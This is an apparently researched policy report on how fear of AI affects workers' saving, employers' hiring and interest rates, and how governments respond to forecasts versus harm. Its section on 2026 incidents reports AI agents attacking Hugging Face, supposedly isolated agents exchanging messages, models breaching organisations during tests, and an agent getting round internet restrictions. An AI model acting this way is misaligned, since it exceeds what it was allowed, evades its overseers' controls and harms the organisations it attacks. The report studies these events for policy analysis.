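US workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were more likely to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, according to *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026). The gap was about 8 percentage points in surveys from December 2024 and December 2025, after allowing for income, age and other differences. Economic theory suggests that workers who fear for their jobs should instead save more while they still earn.

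Many of them may have had no money left to save. In 2025, 35% of workers whose pay bought less than the year before expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those whose pay bought the same amount. The survey recorded what people expected to do, and bank records might show something different.

*Threats of AI?*, by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found that workers in Luxembourg who saw a greater risk from technology paid more into voluntary pension plans, especially if their jobs were less stable. Pension contributions are closer to real behaviour than stated plans are. The Luxembourg workers may have been better able to afford them, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish that.

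There is also evidence that people cut their spending before an expected layoff, whatever its cause. If workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI do the same, a false forecast could hurt shops and restaurants even if nobody loses an office job.

Most evidence on retraining is about intentions. A survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries found that those who felt more at risk from technology were more willing to retrain (Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment, *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain*, 2022). The survey predates ChatGPT, and it measured willingness, not actual retraining. Enrolment in undergraduate certificate courses in the United States rose by 10.2% in the year to spring 2026 (National Student Clearinghouse, *Spring Enrollment*, 2026), but that figure doesn't show how many of the new students were responding to AI.

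### What employers and insurers do

Firms can protect themselves by not hiring people they may soon not need. Employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the parts of the US economy most exposed to AI in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, according to *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper. The main cause was a drop in hiring. US payroll records to June 2026 show a similar pattern. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

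These results fit with the lack of a clear effect on layoffs and vacancies, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without dismissing anyone, and vacancies for experienced staff can hide the drop in junior hiring. Goldman estimates that AI removes about 11,000 US jobs a month. Over two years that would be 264,000 jobs, well under 1% of the total, while the average worker thinks she has a 20% chance of losing her job.

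It is hard to say whether forecasts caused the drop in hiring. The drop began immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much, so some employers may have acted on what they expected AI to do. But interest rates were rising sharply in 2022, which also discourages hiring. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare what individual firms expected with how many people they later hired.

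The evidence is weakest for insurers. They can protect themselves by excluding damage caused by AI from their policies, which passes the loss to the customer without making it less likely. The official would have to ask the insurance regulator how common such exclusions are and whether forecasts or past claims led to them. If the exclusions are common, a hospital might discover only after an AI error that it has to pay the damages itself.

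### Should transformative AI raise interest rates?

If enough people expect transformative AI, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise because people would want to save less and borrow more. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) consider two cases, one in which AI makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and one in which it causes human extinction. Expecting either outcome gives people less reason to save, since they would be much richer in the first case and dead in the second.

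Economists call the underlying relationship the Ramsey rule. With a term for extinction, it is

r = ρ + δ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to someone as she gets richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and δ is zero, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

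Investors who are unsure about AI will move rates much less. Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year for 20 years and then, if transformative AI arrives, by 30% a year for ten. The same values of ρ and γ give the following rates on a 30-year bond.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives after 20 years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

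The rate rises slowly at first because the bond keeps its full value to savers if transformative AI does not arrive. In this simple model, a chance P of transformative AI within T years can raise the T-year rate by at most −ln(1 − P)/T. For a 20% chance within 30 years, the limit is about 0.7 percentage points, whether AI brings riches or extinction. Low rates are therefore evidence against near-certain transformative AI, but barely evidence against a 20% chance.

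Chow and colleagues tested whether growth and interest rates move together, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real rates tended to precede higher growth. But their longest bond series, from the UK, starts in 1985, so by 2022 it covered fewer than two separate 20-year periods. They acknowledge that the data points are not independent, and they also tested the link with patents and growth forecasts.

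When Chow and colleagues first set out the argument online, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026 Halperin discussed why interest rates still did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). METR has since measured the acceleration at Anthropic, so the official should check the current yield on long inflation-linked bonds before citing markets to her minister.

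One objection is that interest rates depend on who gets the growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which people's circumstances differ. The interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. In the Ramsey rule, g is the growth of people's own consumption, so a worker who expects AI to take her wages may want to save more even if the economy booms. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite result. In that model, a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, and competition for wealth beforehand raises one-year rates to between 10% and 16%. Reasonable assumptions can produce either result, so rates are a poor guide to when AI will arrive unless one also knows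 who will own it.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that growth may lead people to save if it brings new goods, such as a cure for dementia, because an extra dollar may be worth more to them later. Few people who expect extinction are likely to borrow heavily, since they would have to repay the loan if the world didn't end.

Share prices are no better a guide. Faster growth would raise profits, but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today, and fear of extinction would lower prices too.

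### Does private protection weaken demand for public protection?

In *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), the sociologist Andrew Szasz argued that Americans responded to environmental dangers by shopping instead of pushing for regulation. Bottled water, water filters and organic food went from niche to mass-market products within a couple of decades. Szasz calls this an inverted quarantine, because healthy people shut themselves in to keep a threatening world out. He also cites Cold War fallout shelters and the move to the suburbs as evidence, according to *Shop Till You Drop?* in The New Atlantis. Szasz doubts that such products work well, and he thinks relying on them has unintended political consequences.

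The worker's course shows how this could happen with AI. A public measure that halves everyone's risk is worth $10,000 to a worker with a 20% risk, but only $7,500 to one whose course has cut her risk to 15%. The second worker still has good reason to support the measure, though less than before she took the course. Szasz's claim is more plausible if people overestimate how much protection they have bought. A worker who wrongly thinks her course has made her safe will see no value in the measure.

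People who feel threatened by AI are more likely than others to support a robot tax or a basic income, but less likely to support more adult training. In 2024 the OECD surveyed more than 27,000 people in 27 countries, and about 35% thought AI was likely to take over their jobs within five years. Around 60% of this group supported a tax on robots, compared with 47% of those who did not feel threatened. About 55% supported a basic income, compared with 50% of the rest. Only about 53% supported more adult training, compared with more than 60% of the rest.

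This is a problem for the labour ministry, because the people its retraining programme is meant for support it less than others do. They may doubt that a course will help in time. This is consistent with the earlier finding that fearful workers are more willing to retrain, since a person can take a course because she has to and still prefer to keep her old job. The ministry might gain their support by paying them an income while they train.

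The survey cannot settle Szasz's claim because it recorded who felt threatened but not who had already protected themselves. It does offer an indirect hint that he is right. In countries that spend more on welfare, people who fear AI are less inclined to support expanding unemployment benefits or introducing a basic income, which suggests that people who already have some protection ask for less. Their support for robot taxes does not fall in the same way, perhaps because neither savings nor benefits preserve jobs.

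Private protection may also divide the public. In the OECD survey, people with higher incomes were more likely to support training and less likely to support a basic income or better unemployment benefits. If they can also save and change careers more easily, a government that hears mainly from them may underestimate how much help everyone else needs.

The ministry could test Szasz's claim with its own programme. If more people apply than it can take, it could award the places by lottery and ask winners and losers a year later which public measures they support. Lower support among the winners would be direct evidence that protecting people individually makes collective protection harder.

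## Why governments tend to act after harm, and what makes them prepare

A minister needs budget approval for a retraining programme, and she needs her party to win the next election if she is to keep her job. US election results suggest that voters reward a government for paying people after a disaster but not for preventing the damage, even when prevention saves far more money. These incentives also affect AI policy, but they explain only part of what governments have done about AI since 2016.

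### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in about 3,000 counties. They sorted federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They took the damage caused by storms, floods, fires and earthquakes from a separate database. Their basic model is

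vote = county + year + β₁(damage) + β₂(relief) + β₃(preparedness) + β₄(previous vote) + error,

where "vote" is the share won by the president's party. Damage and spending are logarithms of the amount per person over the three years before the election. The county term absorbs lasting differences between places and the year term absorbs national swings, so the model mainly asks whether a county votes differently when it receives more money than usual.

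Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Yet preparedness worked. Healy and Malhotra found that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. In money, that was $49.4 million of damage avoided for $6.7 million, or $7.37 for each dollar. The benefit continues in later cycles but shrinks, because flood walls wear out and money could earn interest elsewhere. With 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, which compound to factors of 1.17 and 1.26 over four years, the total value of a dollar is

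7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ 15.

The $15 estimate has a 95% range of about $3 to $27, as implied by the published standard error. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project may return less. But even $3 for each dollar spent is a good return, and from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent only $195 million a year on preparedness, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

The gap between relief and preparedness spending also widened. For each dollar of relief, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that the gap grew partly because critics of the agency's response to the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew had focused on its failure to help victims. Counties that suffered more damage received more relief, but no significant increase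 in spending to prepare for the next disaster.

Healy and Malhotra found more support for the explanation that voters reward money paid to them personally than for the explanation that presidents get no credit because projects finish after they have left office. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Projects that began and ended within a single term won no votes, and neither did especially large ones.

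It is unknown whether people would also reward preparedness that came as a personal payment. Few programmes have worked that way, so the estimate is four times less precise than the estimate for relief, and it is compatible with a reward as large as the one for relief. This matters to a labour ministry because a training allowance is a personal payment, unlike a new forecasting unit.

Voters may also care more about preparedness than their votes show. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found more public interest in preparedness funding than earlier work had suggested. They think legislators misjudge the public and could win votes by funding preparedness. This interest is compatible with how people vote, because someone can tell a pollster they favour flood walls and still not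 know on election day whether the government built any. Even Americans who live where wildfires or hurricanes are common are no more willing than others to pay for preparation.

### Terms, budgets, blame and rivals

Short terms in office still matter to ministers, even if they did not explain the disaster votes. In the calculation above, only about a third of the $15 arrives within the first four years. If a programme takes five years to reach workers, the minister who starts it has to defend its cost in each budget, but her successor will probably open the first courses.

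Annual budgets add to the problem because they record what a government spends but not the losses it avoids. A retraining programme competes each year with hospitals and schools for a fixed sum. After a disaster, governments often find money outside the annual budget. The US Congress, for example, usually pays for relief after large disasters by passing supplementary spending laws.

Ministers also fear blame for precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. In 1976 US health officials expected a swine flu pandemic, and President Ford launched a national vaccination campaign. More than 40 million people had the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. The government stopped the campaign after some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control soon lost his job.

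A minister who thinks only about blame will prepare when

p > N / (N + U),

where p is the chance of the harm, N is the blame for a needless precaution and U is the blame for being caught unprepared. If being unprepared costs her four times as much as a false alarm, she prepares when p is above 20%. If every other government is unprepared too, people may blame her less, and when U falls to the level of N she waits until p is above 50%. For society, a measure that costs a twentieth of the damage it prevents is worth buying at 5%. A minister can thus make a decision that is sensible for her and bad for the country without misjudging the danger at all.

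When states compete, a government may want a precaution but refuse to take it alone. Suppose each of two countries scores 10 if both pause AI development, 4 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while the other races. If a country scores 8 by racing alone, it should pause when it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause, so inspections that prove the other has paused could be enough to get both to pause. If it scores 12 by racing alone, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and an agreement would need penalties for racing as well as inspections.

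Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted in Common Dreams, describes AI developers' position in similar terms. He said developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. He thinks they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible competitors would otherwise build it first.

### What moved AI policy up to 2025

For each major step in AI policy, the official can ask what came before it and whether the step would probably have happened without it. The last column below is a judgement, since governments rarely act for a single reason.

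| Step | Forecast or warning | Event | Probably moved mainly by |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House reports, 2016 | Estimates of jobs at risk from automation | Rapid progress in machine learning | Forecasts |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Experts' warnings about extinction | Release of ChatGPT | Both |
| EU AI Act, 2021–24 | Concern about more capable models | Cases of biased automated decisions; ChatGPT during the negotiations | Events |
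| Delay to parts of the Act, 2026 | None | Late technical standards; industry pressure | Neither |
| US change of course, 2025 | Belief in a race with China | A new president | The election |
| State laws on advanced AI, 2025–26 | Warnings about catastrophic misuse | Little action by Congress | Warnings |

The White House reports of 2016 show how little a forecast can achieve when a change of government soon makes it irrelevant. In December of that year, President Obama's staff published a study of AI and the economy, citing estimates that between 9% and 47% of US jobs were at risk. It recommended more training and better support for people who lose their jobs. Donald Trump took office a month later, and in March 2017 his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away.

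The launch of ChatGPT had a much larger effect, although it was not a disaster. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that members of Congress proposed 88 bills about AI in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, a rise of 440%, and enacted 14. The laws mostly addressed specific uses and concerns. For example, three states passed laws on AI-generated content in political advertising.

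Britain held the Bletchley summit a year after ChatGPT's release, and well-known researchers had spent much of that year warning that AI could cause human extinction. Similar warnings had circulated for a decade without leading to a summit. ChatGPT probably made governments listen, and the warnings probably determined what they discussed.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, focusing on uses such as hiring and credit, where automated decisions had already harmed people. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postpones duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.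 The EU thus acted on a harm people were already suffering while delaying measures meant to prevent future harm.

In the United States, the change of course in 2025 followed an election, and no new forecast or accident explains it. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January. On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at a summit in Paris. Brundage's *Emergency blog post* summarises the speech as discouraging overregulation and stressing the benefits of AI and US leadership. Fortune (2025) described the United States and China as in an AI arms race while Washington also clashed with Europe over rules.

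But forecasts had influenced the race itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three ideas became popular among US policymakers: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these ideas suggested that the US should deny China advanced chips. Washington also had older reasons to restrict technology exports to China, so the forecasts don't fully explain the policy. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of AI forecasts shaping a major policy, though many of the forecasters had hoped for caution.

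State laws are the best evidence that a government can act on a predicted harm. California's law on the most advanced models, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both address catastrophes that have not happened. Both mainly require developers to publish or report information, which is a much lighter burden than restrictions on what they build. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Legislators can apparently act on a forecast when the measure imposes little burden. This fits the blame formula, since a needless reporting rule makes few people angry.

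### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

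Companies and governments then took many steps in a short time. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September a US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models again that month after further incidents. Some of these incidents involved agents probing US government websites. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

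The evidence that the attack caused these responses is stronger for some than for others.

The case is strongest for the pauses, because OpenAI suffered the failures itself and explained its decisions. Accounts differ on which incident led to the September pause. The Associated Press tied it to the probing of government sites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's own report, tied it to an agent that got round internet restrictions on 20 September. In both accounts, an incident came first and the company gave it as the reason.

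Judging only by the dates of the public announcements, the FTC investigation looks similar, but it probably has another origin. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have widened the investigation or made the FTC more willing to confirm it, but cannot have prompted it.

The accord is the hardest case to attribute. Trump had publicly rejected guardrails on AI by mid-September, but two weeks later he signed an accord about them. In between, Amodei published his call for a slowdown, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, and Trump agreed on an AI dialogue with China's president, Xi Jinping. The incidents probably prompted much of that activity, but nobody can say whether the attack alone would have led to the accord.

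The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI itself had called for mandatory national rules three weeks earlier. The incidents seem to have prompted the president to act when he did, but his existing opposition to regulation seems to have limited how far he went.

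Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further, proposing to ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years, and to pause advanced AI until regulations exist. OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026), a summary written by AI, describes the bill as already introduced, but Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that he would introduce it "soon". He was reacting to a warning about AI from Coxon, another Anthropic employee. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that Sanders also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September, with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. The proposal and the briefing show that politicians are paying attention, but the official should not count them as measures.

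Britain's response also suggests that incidents alone are not enough to produce laws. The British government could read the same reports about Hugging Face, but its AI update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced models.

In November, Anthropic announced that it had passed its own threshold for accelerated research. This was a different kind of test for governments because nobody had been harmed. A government that adopts a rule in response will have acted on evidence of a danger before it caused any harm. By December 2026, it was too early to tell whether any government would do so.

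### What officials and politicians believe

Officials already believe that AI matters. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials of US counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, asking mostly about the years 2025 to 2050.

| View of local US officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who think so | 43% | 68% |
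| Democrats who think so | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Support for regulation rose by 18 points between the two surveys, far more than sampling error would explain. Hatz and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT in that period is a likely cause, though they cannot rule out others. If they are right, a product that officials could try for themselves raised support more than years of forecasts had, and it also changed their expectations for 2100, about which it provided very little evidence.

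Local officials also like the kind of measure the labour ministry is planning. About 76% thought retraining would be a beneficial response to AI, while 58% rejected a universal basic income. Yet 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face any in the next few years. Officials who don't expect to make these decisions have little reason to prepare, even if they agree that AI needs regulation. These figures for local politicians may not apply to ministers or members of Congress.

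Members of Congress voiced concern about AGI at a June 2025 hearing on competition with China. One witness, Beall (2025), told them that the country was in two races, one for commercial dominance and a less familiar one towards superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of automated AI research. Raja Krishnamoorthi announced a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. He also played a clip from *The Matrix* and presented the film's army of machines as a warning about AGI in Chinese hands (US Congress, 2025).

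At the same time, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it a few days later, after state politicians of both parties objected. Even while members were alarmed about superintelligence, Congress came close to blocking the only governments that were legislating about AI.

Politicians who worry about AI focus mainly on current problems. At a 2026 House roundtable, described in an article on Rep. Min's website, members raised government data in chatbots, fake pornographic images, and the use of AI in the war with Iran. One member also asked whether an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to take part in a military strike, which would once have been a question for a scenario report.

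Vance is the best-known politician to have read a long-range AI forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that he read AI 2027, the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues. AI 2027 cannot explain the position he took in his Paris speech, because it was published after the speech, in April 2025. The remarks Transformer quotes from the June hearing do not mention AI 2027, although Moran's question concerns the process at the centre of its plot.

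There is also little sign that AI 2027 changed that position. In an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025, Vance said he did not know whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He worried that if the US paused and China did not, Americans would become dependent on Chinese AI. In the race ending of AI 2027, competition with China leads both countries to disaster, but a reader who already sees China as the main danger can easily take the story as a reason to go faster.

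By September 2026 Vance sounded more hesitant. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he was uneasy about some uses of AI and about people treating it as a person. These concerns are about present products, and nothing connects them to AI 2027. The official can tell her minister that a vice president read a forecast, but she can't say that it changed US policy.

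### Committees, commissioners and games

Some countries have tried to make looking ahead part of somebody's job. Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its members are sitting politicians from all the main parties, and they reply to a report on the future that each government must produce. The committee is valuable because it keeps long-term questions in front of people who vote on laws, but it rarely handles bills itself, so it is hard to point to a decision it changed.

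Wales gives the clearest example of a changed decision. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long term, and the Future Generations Commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations, but cannot overrule them. The commissioner at the time opposed a new motorway near Newport. In 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the road, although a planning inspector had recommended it. He cited the cost and said the environmental damage would have been reason enough on its own to reject it. The law and the commissioner's campaign probably contributed, but an expensive road with many opponents might have failed anyway.

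These foresight units are also vulnerable to closure, because people don't notice the harm they prevent. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money, and so lost its own source of analysis on new technologies two decades before it needed advice on AI. Israel's parliament appointed a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. He had some power to delay bills, because he could ask for time to study them. The American office had no such power and was closed anyway, so avoiding conflict with legislators does not guarantee a unit's survival.

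Governments have also tried scenario exercises. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports that about 30 people attended, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. They discussed five scenarios for 2030 that varied in how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers lead the field. In the mildest, AI stalls at its present level. Three of the others involve superintelligence held by several rivals, by one actor or by nobody.

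The workshop mainly concluded that governments must prepare for the whole range of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. The organisers had chosen the scenarios to show neglected risks to security, so the conclusion partly reflects that choice. Their recommendations range from stronger cyber defences to preventing anyone from developing AGI until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. They warn that only one or two years might be left, but their report came out in 2026, at least nine months after the workshop. The report does not show that Canada's government adopted any of the recommendations.

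RAND has taken the method furthest and says it has run hundreds of simulations in which players respond to a crisis caused by advanced AI (*"Day After" AGI Games*). *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very fast, which could overwhelm existing safety nets. The overall finding was that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

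This is directly relevant to the labour ministry, but it is evidence about what informed people think, not about the labour market. RAND's scenarios assume that AGI advances faster than governments can regulate it, so players were likely to find the existing tools too slow. It is more useful to know which tools they first found they lacked. An official could run such a game with her own unemployment rules and note when they fail, for example when claims exceed the number her offices can process in a week.

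Readers can easily confuse this study with RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which also covers 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026. The periods overlap and both reports include the business and civil society scenario, so they may count some of the same games, and it would probably be wrong to cite them together as 52 games.

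*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise in which players wanted governments to build three things before a crisis: rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that can withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan. These priorities look sensible after the Hugging Face attack, but there is no evidence that any government had adopted them because of the game.

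| Attempt | What it can do | Evidence of a changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Reply to the government's reports on the future | Debate, but no clear case |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Review and recommend | The Newport motorway, with other causes |
| Canadian workshop, 2025 | Recommend | None published |
| RAND's games | Train players and report their views | None published |

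A game may still change what a player does in a real crisis a year later, but a report written soon after the game could not show this. To find out, RAND or a government could follow up with the players. It could also invite officials at random from a list of volunteers, then compare the plans their departments later write with those from the departments of volunteers who weren't invited.

### When it is reasonable to wait for harm

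Reacting to harm has advantages. A government that acts afterwards knows who suffered and how, so it can aim its measure at that problem and show voters why the measure is necessary. It also avoids paying to prepare for dangers that never arrive. The state laws on political deepfakes and the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images are narrow and easy to explain because legislators knew exactly what they wanted to stop.

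The argument gets stronger with the number of possible dangers. Suppose there are n of them, only one will occur, and nobody knows which. Preparing for each costs K. Preparing for all of them costs nK, while waiting costs the first harm, h, plus K to prevent a repetition. Waiting is cheaper as long as

h < (n − 1)K.

If ten dangers each cost 10 to prepare for, waiting is better when the first harm costs less than 90. A government that tried to prepare for every scenario in every report would waste a lot of money.

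If the first harm costs 200, preparing for everything is better, because it costs 100 and waiting costs 210. A third option is often cheaper. Suppose that spending 20 on general capacity, such as the analysts and response plans that RAND's players wanted, would halve the first harm whichever danger occurs. If that harm would otherwise cost 80, the total is 70, compared with 90 for waiting and 100 for preparing for everything.

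The formula also assumes that the country survives the first harm largely intact. A misaligned superintelligence would leave no second chance, and a long failure of the power grid might cause greater losses than any government could cover. If the response takes five years, as the retraining programme does, the government pays for several harms rather than one before the response works. Even a country that learns from a disaster may respond slowly. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed 307 people in England, but the Thames Barrier came into operation only in 1982.

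Governments also can't react to harm until somebody notices it. Hugging Face disclosed its breach within days because it was the victim and knew it. The breaches by Anthropic's models went back to April, but the public didn't learn of them until the end of July, so no government could react during those months.

For the labour ministry, this is the most serious weakness. Job losses from AI may never produce a day like 16 July. Firms that stop hiring junior staff do not announce it, the young people they would have hired do not know which firms those were, and each month looks much like the one before. A government that waits for such an event could wait for years while the damage accumulates.

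The official's payroll trigger, with its 30-day deadline for the employment minister, would supply the missing event by setting a date on which the press and the opposition can demand an answer about a gradual decline. Their attention may last only a few weeks, so the bill and the budget request should be ready beforehand. She could also make the first measure a training allowance paid directly to the people affected, since Healy and Malhotra found that direct payments were the only kind of disaster spending voters rewarded.
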